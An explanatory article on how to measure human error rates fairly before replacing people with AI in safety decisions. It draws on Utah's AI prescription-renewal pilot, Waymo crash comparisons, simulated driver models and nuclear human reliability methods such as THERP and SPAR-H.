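# Measuring human performance before replacing people with AI in safety decisions

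## What a human baseline is and what depends on it

A human baseline is a measurement or estimate of how well people do a task, which evaluators compare with an AI system's performance on the same task. It matters most when an AI system takes over a safety decision that a person or team used to make. Companies and regulators often defend such a substitution by claiming that the system is at least as safe as the people it replaces. Checking this claim requires a credible figure for how often those people fail.

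Utah began a substitution of this kind in January 2026. A chatbot from the company Doctronic renews residents' prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the user's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals are sent, and the next 1,000 afterward. After that, the system works alone unless its own rules require a clinician. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, state officials spoke of "maintaining the same safety and quality standards patients expect".

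Testing that promise takes two failure rates, one for the AI and one for the people, and each is a simple fraction:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure

Exposure is the number of opportunities to fail, such as prescription renewals decided or miles driven. If an AI system wrongly renews 20 prescriptions in 10,000 and doctors wrongly renew 30 in 10,000, the error rates are 0.2% and 0.3%, and the AI is safer by a third. "Safer than humans" means exactly that the AI has fewer failures per unit of exposure.

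The Utah figures in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) give neither rate. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Of the renewals they reviewed, physicians flagged 13 for safety concerns, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI each time. Nonalgorithmic does not say how many renewals were reviewed, so the rate of flagged renewals is unknown. Thirteen is 0.6% of all 2,317 requests and 2.2% of 600 completed renewals, but it would be more than 4% of the reviewed renewals if physicians reviewed only 300. The company also reports 97% agreement with human doctors, but an agreement rate treats the doctor's decision as correct, so it cannot measure doctors' errors or show that the AI performs better than they do.

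There is even less data on human performance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report prescription renewals accepted and denied, agreement rates, complaints, and any adverse outcomes it learns of, but not an error rate for doctors renewing prescriptions by themselves.

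### Five things that must match

Even with both rates in hand, the comparison is fair only if five things correspond on the two sides.

- The task. Utah's medical licensing board holds that each renewal calls for a fresh look at dose, side effects, contraindications and interactions, as News From The States reported. A doctor who merely confirms that a prescription is still valid does a smaller job, and her error rate on it says little about the larger one. The mix of cases counts too: Doctronic's list leaves out controlled substances and injectables, so a rate for all of a doctor's renewals would include drugs the AI never handles. A first prescription is a different task again. Utah began a pilot of AI-issued first prescriptions for acne in October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and a baseline for renewals would not carry over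 to it.
- The people or system. The human rate should describe the comparator, meaning the particular people, tools, checks and conditions that the AI would displace. The AI rate should describe the system as it will run. In the pilot's first phase a physician approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, as the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the medical board, so results from that phase belong to an AI and a doctor working together.
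- The conditions. These include the information at hand, the time available, the workload and the stress. A doctor with last month's blood tests on the screen and a doctor with only a list of dispensed drugs face different odds of a mistake.
- The definition of failure. One reviewer may count every disagreement with a doctor, another only the renewals that injured someone. The law firm Hooper Lundy relayed a grading of the reported Utah incidents that ran from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", so the two reviewers would arrive at very different totals.
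- The exposure. Failures per request, per completed renewal and per patient per year are three different rates. If the AI hands its hard requests to doctors, those requests belong in the exposure of the whole service but not in the AI's own.

People who test AI models have arrived at similar rules. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework for comparing AI with people, calls for human baselines in which people get the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI. Practice lags behind these rules, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found baselines with small convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

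Utah's officials considered what human care to compare Doctronic with, but their reasoning was flawed. Critics wanted Doctronic, the AI in the pilot, to read each patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that such a review is "not the prevailing empirical baseline". Covering clinicians approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth doctors often lack the patient's earlier records, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own file. These practices are relevant because the AI should be compared with the care patients really get, not an ideal version of it. But the office then conceded that these settings are not interchangeable with the pilot. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember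 her. Missing records also matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews.

The larger problem is that the office compared the information used in renewals without comparing how often they go wrong. It showed that many clinicians renew prescriptions on little evidence, but it had no figure for how often they make mistakes. It also acknowledged that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited.

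A mismatch in just one of the five can reverse a result. Suppose people doing a task in a university laboratory fail once in 100 attempts, while an AI system doing the same task at work fails once in 1,000. The AI looks ten times safer. Alan Swain, an early specialist in human error, warned against this kind of comparison in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963). He wrote that error rates in ordinary operations are often a hundredth of the laboratory rate or lower, because experimenters design their studies to produce many errors so that they need fewer subjects. If the rate at work is a hundredth of the laboratory rate, the same people fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the AI fails ten times as often as they do. Correcting for a mismatch can also raise the estimate of human error. Swain expected accuracy to deteriorate grossly under high stress, which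 laboratories rarely reproduce.

### Accuracy, harm and acceptable risk

Calling an AI system "better than a doctor" can mean that it is right more often, that it hurts fewer people, or that its risk is worth taking. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

In an invented example, doctors and an AI each decide the same 10,000 renewal requests. The doctors get 300 wrong and the AI 200, so the AI is more accurate on average, at 98% against 97%. But most of the doctors' mistakes are needless refusals, after which the patient only has to make a phone call, and just five lead to serious harm. The AI more often renews a drug that should have been stopped because of a recent blood test, and ten of its mistakes lead to serious harm, twice as many as the doctors'. A more accurate decision-maker can do more serious harm whenever some errors are worse than others, which is true of nearly every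 safety decision.

Whether a risk is acceptable is a different question, because the answer depends on what people gain by taking the risk and what they would do otherwise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended its pilot mostly on these grounds. It cited estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed, and that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Without the chatbot, some of those adults might not get a renewal at all. The office judged that the data from the pilot would probably outweigh the remaining risks, and recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to link their health records. It wrote that the safety of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence". The office's argument may well justify a closely watched trial, but it does not show that the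 AI fails less often than doctors do.

A system could also harm fewer patients than doctors do and still meet reasonable objections. One objection, which no failure rate, however low, can settle, concerns who is responsible for a mistake. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on this problem. A doctor's error has a named clinician, a license, a board and an insurer behind it, while responsibility for an automated error is spread across the developer, a contracted physician, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

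### Human reliability analysis

Long before anyone proposed an AI prescriber, engineers were using human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods that identify possible human failures and estimate their probability. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces HRA to American work on weapons reliability in the 1950s. Swain, a psychologist at the nuclear weapons contractor Sandia, became the central figure in HRA. In 1962 he presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the first formal HRA method. For the rest of the decade, he and his colleagues gathered error data, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale risk model of American nuclear plants, used THERP. Swain and H. E. Guttmann published the finished method in 1983 in their *Handbook of human-reliability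 analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

In a nuclear plant, HRA is one part of a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the chains of events that could end in an accident, with a probability at each link. Some links are mechanical, such as a pump that does not start. Others are human failure events, in which a person or crew fails to do a required action, usually within a set time. For each of these, the analyst estimates a human error probability (HEP), the chance of failure each time the task comes up. Boring puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, describe three jobs for the analyst: work out which human actions matter and in what circumstances, estimate how likely each is to fail, and where necessary find ways to help people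 do better.

Swain's 1963 procedure for human reliability analysis (HRA) was meant to reduce the effects of human error by changing the equipment, procedures and training around the crew, while keeping the crew itself. It has five steps. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists the human operations, predicts an error rate for each, works out the effect on the system, and recommends changes. The analyst then repeats the steps until the loss from human error is acceptably small. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, call this the formative use of HRA and suggest that it is where the method achieves most. They also describe a summative use, in which the overall failure probability supports a decision such as whether to license a plant, and warn against overconfidence in the numbers when they are used this way. Regulators have long relied on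 these figures, but the figures were not designed to show whether the operators should be there at all. The Reactor Safety Study, as Forester and colleagues note, took the view that the good operators do probably outweighs their errors, and a list of error probabilities leaves out most of that good.

The change of purpose also requires more precise estimates, because an error that hardly affects a ranking can reverse a decision about substitution. Suppose an analyst estimates that three crew actions fail once in 50, once in 500 and once in 5,000 occasions, and every estimate is five times too high. The ranking is still right, and the plant's managers still fix the worst problem first. Now suppose an AI system that fails once in 1,000 occasions could replace the crew on the middle task. The AI appears to fail half as often as the crew, but the crew's true rate is 1 in 2,500, so the AI fails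 two and a half times as often. Swain himself told Boring that the data tables in THERP "were not written in stone", and that he was disappointed by the failure to collect harder data.

### How sure a measured rate is

Rates that come from direct counting are also uncertain, because a small sample can give a rate that is too high or too low by chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit reasonably well with the sample. They usually use a 95% interval. If researchers drew many new samples and calculated an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

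Suppose reviewers check 200 renewals by an AI and find 4 failures (2%), then check 200 by doctors and find 8 (4%). Someone could truthfully write in a press release that the AI made half as many errors. But the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 5% for the AI and about 1.7% to 7.7% for the doctors. If the two were equally safe, chance alone would still produce a gap this wide roughly three times in ten. With 20,000 renewals on each side and the same percentages, the intervals shrink to about 1.8–2.2% and 3.7–4.3%, and chance no longer plausibly explains the gap.

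A count of zero also needs careful interpretation. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September. If one renewal in 200 led to an adverse event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 600 renewals. The chance of a reported zero would be higher if the company did not hear of every event.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. Suppose the AI was going to replace family doctors who had the full record open, but the reviewers in the example had picked doctors who were clearing a refill queue at the end of a shift. A sample of 20,000 renewals would then have given them a very precise estimate of the wrong group's performance.

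## Choosing which humans, with which tools, to compare against

"Human doctors" can mean anyone from a specialist with the full record open to a trainee at the end of a night shift, and the choice among them can decide whether an AI system looks safe. The right comparator depends on what question the comparison is meant to answer. The table lists six possible comparators for the earlier example of an AI that wrongly renews 20 prescriptions in 10,000, with an invented error rate for each.

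| Comparator | Question it answers | Wrong renewals per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All doctors who now do the job, including tired and impaired ones | Would patients be safer than they are today? | 30 |
| An attentive, competent doctor | Does the AI meet the standard we expect of a person? | 18 |
| The best specialists | Is the AI as good as people can be? | 6 |
| An ordinary doctor with modern prescribing software | Would better tools do as much good as the AI? | 15 |
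| The whole existing process, including a pharmacist's check | Would the service as a whole become safer? | 12 |
| An ordinary doctor assisted by the same AI | Is it better to remove the doctor or to help her? | 10 |

The AI is safer than the current average for doctors but less safe than every other comparator in the table. A health official who wants to know whether patients will come to more harm next year needs the current average, because tired doctors treat patients too. A licensing board needs a different comparison, because it expects a new doctor to be competent and attentive, not just to make fewer mistakes than a group that includes exhausted and impaired colleagues. Comparison with the best specialists matters mainly when a company claims that its system beats any human, or when the patients would otherwise have seen a specialist.

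A clinic could buy its doctors better software instead of replacing them with AI, so the AI should outperform doctors who have that software. Some studies wrongly test doctors without even their usual tools.

A comparison with a whole process should include the same checks on both sides. In the table, the doctors make 30 mistakes and the pharmacist catches 18, so 12 get through. The AI makes 20 mistakes before any check, and the pharmacist will probably still be there after the AI replaces the doctors. If she catches the same share of the AI's mistakes, 8 get through, and the new process is safer than the old one. If the AI replaces her as well, all 20 get through.

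Comparing the AI with a doctor who uses the same AI separates the value of the AI from the value of removing the doctor. In the invented figures, the AI cuts the doctor's errors from 30 to 10, but errors rise to 20 when the AI works alone. The physician-approved phase of Utah's pilot could supply a real error count for doctors using the AI if someone also counted the mistakes that both the AI and the physician missed.

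### Drivers of newer cars

Driving is a rare case in which researchers changed the comparator and kept nearly everything else the same. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, to compare insurance claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. In the first study, *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues built a baseline from more than 600,000 claims on private cars and 125 billion miles of driving, and matched it to the zip codes where Waymo operates. They used liability claims, which concern harm that the insured driver may have to pay for, so readers can learn little from the results about crashes that other people caused. Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims in over 3.8 million driverless miles.

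That baseline covered private cars of every age. Newer cars have safety features that older ones lack, such as automatic emergency braking, so a second Swiss Re study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), added a baseline for recent models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 9 property damage claims and 2 bodily injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from the baseline for all drivers.

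| Human comparator | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of recent vehicles | 86% | 90% |

Drivers of recent vehicles must have had about a fifth fewer injury claims per mile than drivers in general, since Waymo's claim rate was 10% of theirs (a 90% reduction) and 8% of the general rate (a 92% reduction). The two-point difference between those reductions makes the change of comparator look smaller than it was. Waymo was far ahead of both groups, but a system only 10% better than all drivers would have been about 12% worse than drivers of recent vehicles.

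The second baseline does not isolate the effect of the tools, because people who drive new cars probably differ from other drivers in age, income and habits. It still includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone.

### Simulated drivers

Nobody has a good figure for how often sober, attentive people crash. Police reports record some of the crashes involving drunk drivers, but not how many miles people drive drunk or sober. Waymo gives this gap on its safety data page as the reason it publishes no crash rate for unimpaired drivers.

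Engineers therefore simulate the attentive driver. They start with a recording or reconstruction of a dangerous moment, such as a car swerving into the lane ahead, and remove whatever the real driver did to avoid a crash. The other car keeps to its original path. A mathematical model determines when and how hard the simulated driver responds, and the simulation shows whether the cars collide. The engineers then run the automated system through the same scene.

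Waymo calls its model NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the clock starts when something violates the driver's expectations, and the response comes sooner if the danger develops quickly. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe the relationship as a straight line:

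response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. It is short when the car ahead brakes hard and longer when it slows gradually. Waymo fitted the line to data from real drivers who were watching the road, and adjusts the difficulty of the test by changing the intercept. Adding 0.2 seconds to the intercept lets a car at 30 mph travel another 2.7 meters before the simulated driver reacts, which makes NIEON easier to beat. For conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo uses a smaller intercept, so the simulated driver reacts sooner.

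To pass, Waymo's system must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries. This applies within each group of similar conflicts, and overall for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur on real roads, so a pass does not imply a particular crash rate.

In simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced serious injury risk by 84%. Waymo's system avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The difference in collisions may amount to very few crashes. In a set of 16, for example, NIEON would have avoided 10 and Waymo's system 12.

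NIEON has one advantage over any real driver, because the software tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps the best outcome, while a person has to pick one. Kusano and colleagues also acknowledge that no human driver is attentive all the time. But NIEON begins to act only after a conflict has started, so it leaves out the collisions a driver would prevent through foresight. Waymo found that its own system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent maneuver, for instance by slowing early to let another car turn. A careful person might have prevented some of those too, but the comparison with NIEON cannot show how many.

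UN Regulation 157 (2021), which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on highways, contains two driver models that help authorities decide which collisions a competent and careful driver could have prevented. Both models can brake but not steer.

The first, the competent and careful driver model, reacts when a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 meters from the center of that lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding. The braking builds over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 meters per second squared, roughly an emergency stop. The Fuzzy Safety Model instead predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It decelerates at up to 4 meters per second squared as a precaution and at up to 6 when a crash is imminent.

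In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another car cut in and the real driver braked in time.

| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
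| Typical timing against the real driver (median) | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The model takes 1.15 seconds to react, however urgent the situation. In that time a car drifting over at half a meter per second moves about 0.6 meters, but one swerving at 1.5 meters per second moves 1.7 meters and may already be in front. The Fuzzy Safety Model, by contrast, was too cautious. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

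A set of near-crashes makes the real drivers look better, since it leaves out the people who failed to brake in time. This probably matters little, because only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, so they were not a group of experts, and a model of a competent and careful driver should do at least as well as they did.

A dangerous system can pass if the driver model used for comparison brakes too late, because collisions that a good driver would have prevented are then treated as unavoidable. If the model brakes too early, a system may fail for a collision that no real driver could have avoided. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that results under Regulation 157 also depend on how engineers reduce real traffic to a few numbers, and that the size of this effect varies with the driver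 model.

### Legal standards

In British law, it is an offense to drive below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this idea to machines. It requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims: that authorized vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorization scheme depends on the principles and on further regulations. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

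The UN's new rules cover automated driving in general, well beyond the scope of Regulation 157. Their central requirement is that a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

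The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on July 30. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement, but they took part in a vote on identical rules under a separate one.

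GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies that concept. A manufacturer may use a simulated driver, a list of expected behaviors or both, and the guidance doesn't presume either approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal standard by outperforming quite different drivers.

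In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed another test, which was that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. If automated cars kill 60 people over the same miles in which human drivers would have killed 100, the balance is positive by 40 lives. The second aim of the British Act, safer roads overall, is a version of this test. The first aim is separate, because a fleet of cars could reduce total deaths and still drive worse than a careful person.

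### The dispute over the average driver

Waymo defends comparing its cars with all local drivers by arguing that this shows how the technology changes the status quo. Researchers evaluated electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking in the same way. Some people drive drunk or distracted, and an automated car that replaces one of them prevents injuries. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance, after correcting for human crashes that never reach police records.

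Even for this purpose, the average driver only approximates the drivers the cars replace. Comparing against the average overstates the benefit when a robotaxi replaces a sober professional driver, and understates it when the passenger would otherwise have driven drunk. Waymo notes that no public data give crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

Critics object that the average is too easy to beat. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) points out that it includes the drunk, the people who are texting and the 80-year-old who should have stopped driving years ago. How much difference they make depends on two shares:

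careful drivers' crash rate ÷ average crash rate = (1 − impaired drivers' share of crashes) ÷ (1 − their share of miles)

Suppose impaired drivers account for 30% of serious crashes and 3% of miles. The other drivers' serious-crash rate per mile is then 72% of the average (0.70 ÷ 0.97). An automated system that is 20% safer than the average would be about 11% more dangerous than those other drivers, while one that is 82% safer than the average would still be 75% safer than they are. The objection therefore matters most for systems that are only slightly safer than the average. It would shrink Waymo's advantage in overall injury rate but probably not reverse it.

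Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for decades, raises a further objection that a large lead does not answer. He argues for comparison with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the surroundings. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had braked, and the child had only minor injuries. Waymo said the event demonstrated the safety benefit of its system. Changing Lanes presents Koopman's view that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared, because parents were dropping off children, cars were double-parked and a crossing guard was at work, and that reaction time is therefore the wrong thing to examine.

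Simple physics supports him. Suppose a child steps out 12 meters ahead, and both drivers brake at 7 meters per second squared. A driver at 20 mph who reacts in 0.8 seconds hits the child at about 8 mph. A driver at 15 mph who takes 1.2 seconds to react stops just short, because she expected trouble and was already driving more slowly. A model like NIEON would not account for this, because it starts from the speed at which the conflict begins.

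Defenders of the average reply that nobody has defined this kind of care in advance. After any crash, someone can say the car should have been going slower, so no system could pass such a test. Changing Lanes treats this as a serious objection but argues that it fails in the Santa Monica case, where the warning signs were obvious beforehand. Pilots and doctors also answer to professional standards of judgment. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes starting the definition with a list of the behaviors a careful and competent driver would show in a given scenario, using European approval rules and the UK Highway Code.

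Regulators also create a risk when they hold back a system that is safer than the average driver, because people who may be drunk or exhausted drive those miles instead. Changing Lanes describes this as the hardest objection to dismiss, but answers that the same reasoning would justify deploying any system that beats the average, no matter how it behaved around children. It also warns that a strict standard could lead companies to avoid busy streets entirely, because any crash there would be hard to defend.

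Koopman and other critics also argue that a lower total can hide new risks to particular groups. In the example of 100 deaths falling to 60, the risk balance would be positive even if pedestrian deaths rose from 15 to 25 while deaths inside cars fell from 85 to 35. Supporters of the average can respond by publishing results for each group, as Waymo does. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

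These figures are good evidence that Waymo has not shifted risk from passengers to pedestrians in general. They don't show whether this holds for smaller groups, such as children near schools. The data include only seven Waymo crashes that injured pedestrians, against about 93 expected from human drivers, and seven is too few to break down by age and place. Changing Lanes proposes that regulators specify in advance how much caution is required in school zones and similar settings, as they already do with speed limits.

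## How human reliability analysis calculates an error probability

Some emergencies happen too rarely for analysts to compare an AI system with a human crew by counting failures. Swiss Re had data on billions of miles of human driving, but nuclear plant operators may never face a particular loss of cooling in their careers. In such cases, analysts use HRA to calculate the error rate. They start with a typical error probability for that kind of task, raise or lower it to suit the conditions, and allow for the chance that somebody catches the mistake.

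Suppose a plant's main pumps stop supplying water to its steam generators, and the crew must start a backup pump. The analyst first defines the human failure event, for example "the crew fails to start the backup pump within 30 minutes of the main pumps stopping". Under this definition, a crew that takes 35 minutes has failed, even if it does everything correctly.

Next, the analyst breaks the crew's task into steps: noticing the alarm, working out what has happened, finding the right procedure and turning the right switch. In THERP, the method Swain developed, the analyst goes down to single buttons and switches and draws the steps as a branching tree, with an error probability at each branch. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) gives detailed instructions for such an analysis. Other methods use much larger steps.

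The analyst then chooses a nominal human error probability (HEP), the chance of failure under ordinary conditions, for each piece of the task and adjusts it for the real conditions. Finally, the analyst accounts for dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, and recovery, where someone detects and corrects an error in time.

### SPAR-H

Risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a simplified method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis). It has only two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 (one failure in 100) for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that diagnosis means all the thinking involved, from interpreting a confusing set of alarms to simply deciding to act. Action is the physical part, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Nearly every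 event in a plant's risk model involves both, so the analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them. Under ordinary conditions, the crew in the example would fail about 1.1% of the time.

The analyst also rates eight performance shaping factors.

| Factor | What it covers | Worst level | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Time available compared with time needed | Inadequate | Expansive |
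| Stress | Mental strain, heavy workload, heat, noise | Extreme | Nominal |
| Complexity | Difficulty and ambiguity of the task | Highly complex | Obvious diagnosis |
| Experience and training | Practice with this kind of event | Low | High |
| Procedures | Written instructions for the task | Not available | Diagnostic or symptom oriented |
| Ergonomics | Displays, controls, labels, software | Missing or misleading | Good |
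| Fitness for duty | Fatigue, illness, drugs, distraction | Unfit | Nominal |
| Work processes | Communication, supervision, safety culture | Poor | Good |

Each level has a multiplier, which is above 1 for adverse conditions, below 1 for helpful ones and 1 for the nominal level. If time is inadequate or the operator is unfit, the analyst instead treats failure as certain. Boring and Blackman acknowledge in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that the method's main documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from.

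Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to rate a factor only if they have enough information and believe it drives performance. Otherwise its multiplier stays at 1. An analyst who knows nothing about the crew's training therefore gets the same number as one who has checked it and found it normal. This default is convenient in a plant's risk model, but it can mislead anyone who takes the result as a description of real people.

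Analysts can also count one problem twice. A shortage of time causes stress, and a complex task takes longer. If the crew has barely enough time (a multiplier of 10) and the analyst also rates stress as high (a multiplier of 2) only because time is short, the estimate rises 20-fold instead of 10-fold. Whaley and colleagues advise choosing the main driver and rating a second factor as adverse only if it is a problem in its own right.

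Suppose the pump crew is under high stress (2), has a procedure that is hard to follow (5) and works with badly laid out displays (10). The estimate for diagnosis is then:

0.01 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 1.0

This implies that the crew never succeeds, although real crews have succeeded in very bad conditions. Another adverse factor would push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore includes a correction, in which N is the nominal value and C is the product of the multipliers:

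HEP = N × C ÷ (N × (C − 1) + 1)

With N = 0.01 and C = 100, this gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.50. The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the probability always stays below 1. Here, a probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 100 gives 100 to 99, so failure is slightly more likely than success.

Correcting for the same conditions raises the action's error probability from 0.001 to about 0.09. The error probability for the whole event is the sum of the two parts' probabilities (0.50 + 0.09) minus the probability that the crew fails at both (0.50 × 0.09), because the sum counts those cases twice. The result is about 0.55.

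Under the SPAR-H worksheets, analysts apply the correction when three or more factors are adverse, while Whaley and colleagues describe it as a remedy for results above 1. The difference matters in this example because the uncorrected diagnosis estimate is exactly 1.0. The three-factor rule can also lower the estimate when conditions get worse. If a crew has little training (10) and bad displays (10), only two factors are adverse and the estimate is 1.0. If the crew is also under high stress, the correction applies and the estimate falls to 0.67.

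Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single HEP should be below 1 in 100,000, and they expect most HEPs for emergencies to lie between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. They point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one per million hours, so an error probability of one in a million would leave out causes of failure at least as likely as the error. A human baseline of exactly 1 in 100,000 may therefore reflect the method's lower limit rather than how well people do the task. An AI system that failed once in 200,000 occasions would then look twice as safe as people only because of that limit.

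### Two checkers and the problem of dependence

Two people check the same safety setting, and each misses 1% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss one error in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Independence is a strong assumption, because the second checker may trust the first and only glance at the setting, or both may rely on the same faulty gauge.

The THERP handbook defines five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails, given that the first has failed. In the table, *k* is the second person's error probability when working independently, and both checkers have an error rate of 1%.

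| Dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first | With *k* = 1% | Both miss the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 6.0% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 15.1% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Under high dependence, the pair misses about 0.5% of errors, 50 times as many as under independence, even though the checkers' individual error rates are the same. An AI system that missed 0.1% would miss ten times as many errors as the independent pair, but only about a fifth as many as the highly dependent pair.

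A more accurate second checker cannot make up for dependence. Even if she made no errors when working alone, under the formula for high dependence she would miss half of the errors that the first checker missed. The same arithmetic applies to a doctor who reviews an AI system's prescription after seeing its recommendation.

Each of the five formulas takes a weighted average of the second person's ordinary error rate and certain failure, with certain failure weighted at 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these weights and recommended that others revise them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Herberger and Boring also criticize the levels for covering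 the range of possible dependence unevenly. For example, no level falls between 50% and 100%.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor. They looked for trials in which a student failed at two related actions and compared them with all the trials in which the earlier action failed. If *w* students fail at the earlier action and *m* of those also fail at the later one, the weight is:

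weight = (*m* ÷ *w* − *k*) ÷ (1 − *k*)

With *k* set to SPAR-H's nominal value for action, 0.001, the estimated weight ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. All eight were above THERP's value for moderate dependence.

These estimates are very uncertain, because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and in six of the eight pairs just one student failed at both actions. In one pair, two students failed at the earlier action and one of them also failed at the later one, which gave a weight of 50%. If one more or one fewer of them had failed at the later action, the weight would have been 100% or zero. In every published pair, at least one student failed at both actions, so the sample leaves out pairs that would have given a weight of zero. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. Their study shows a way to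 measure dependence, but it does not show that THERP's weights are too low for real crews.

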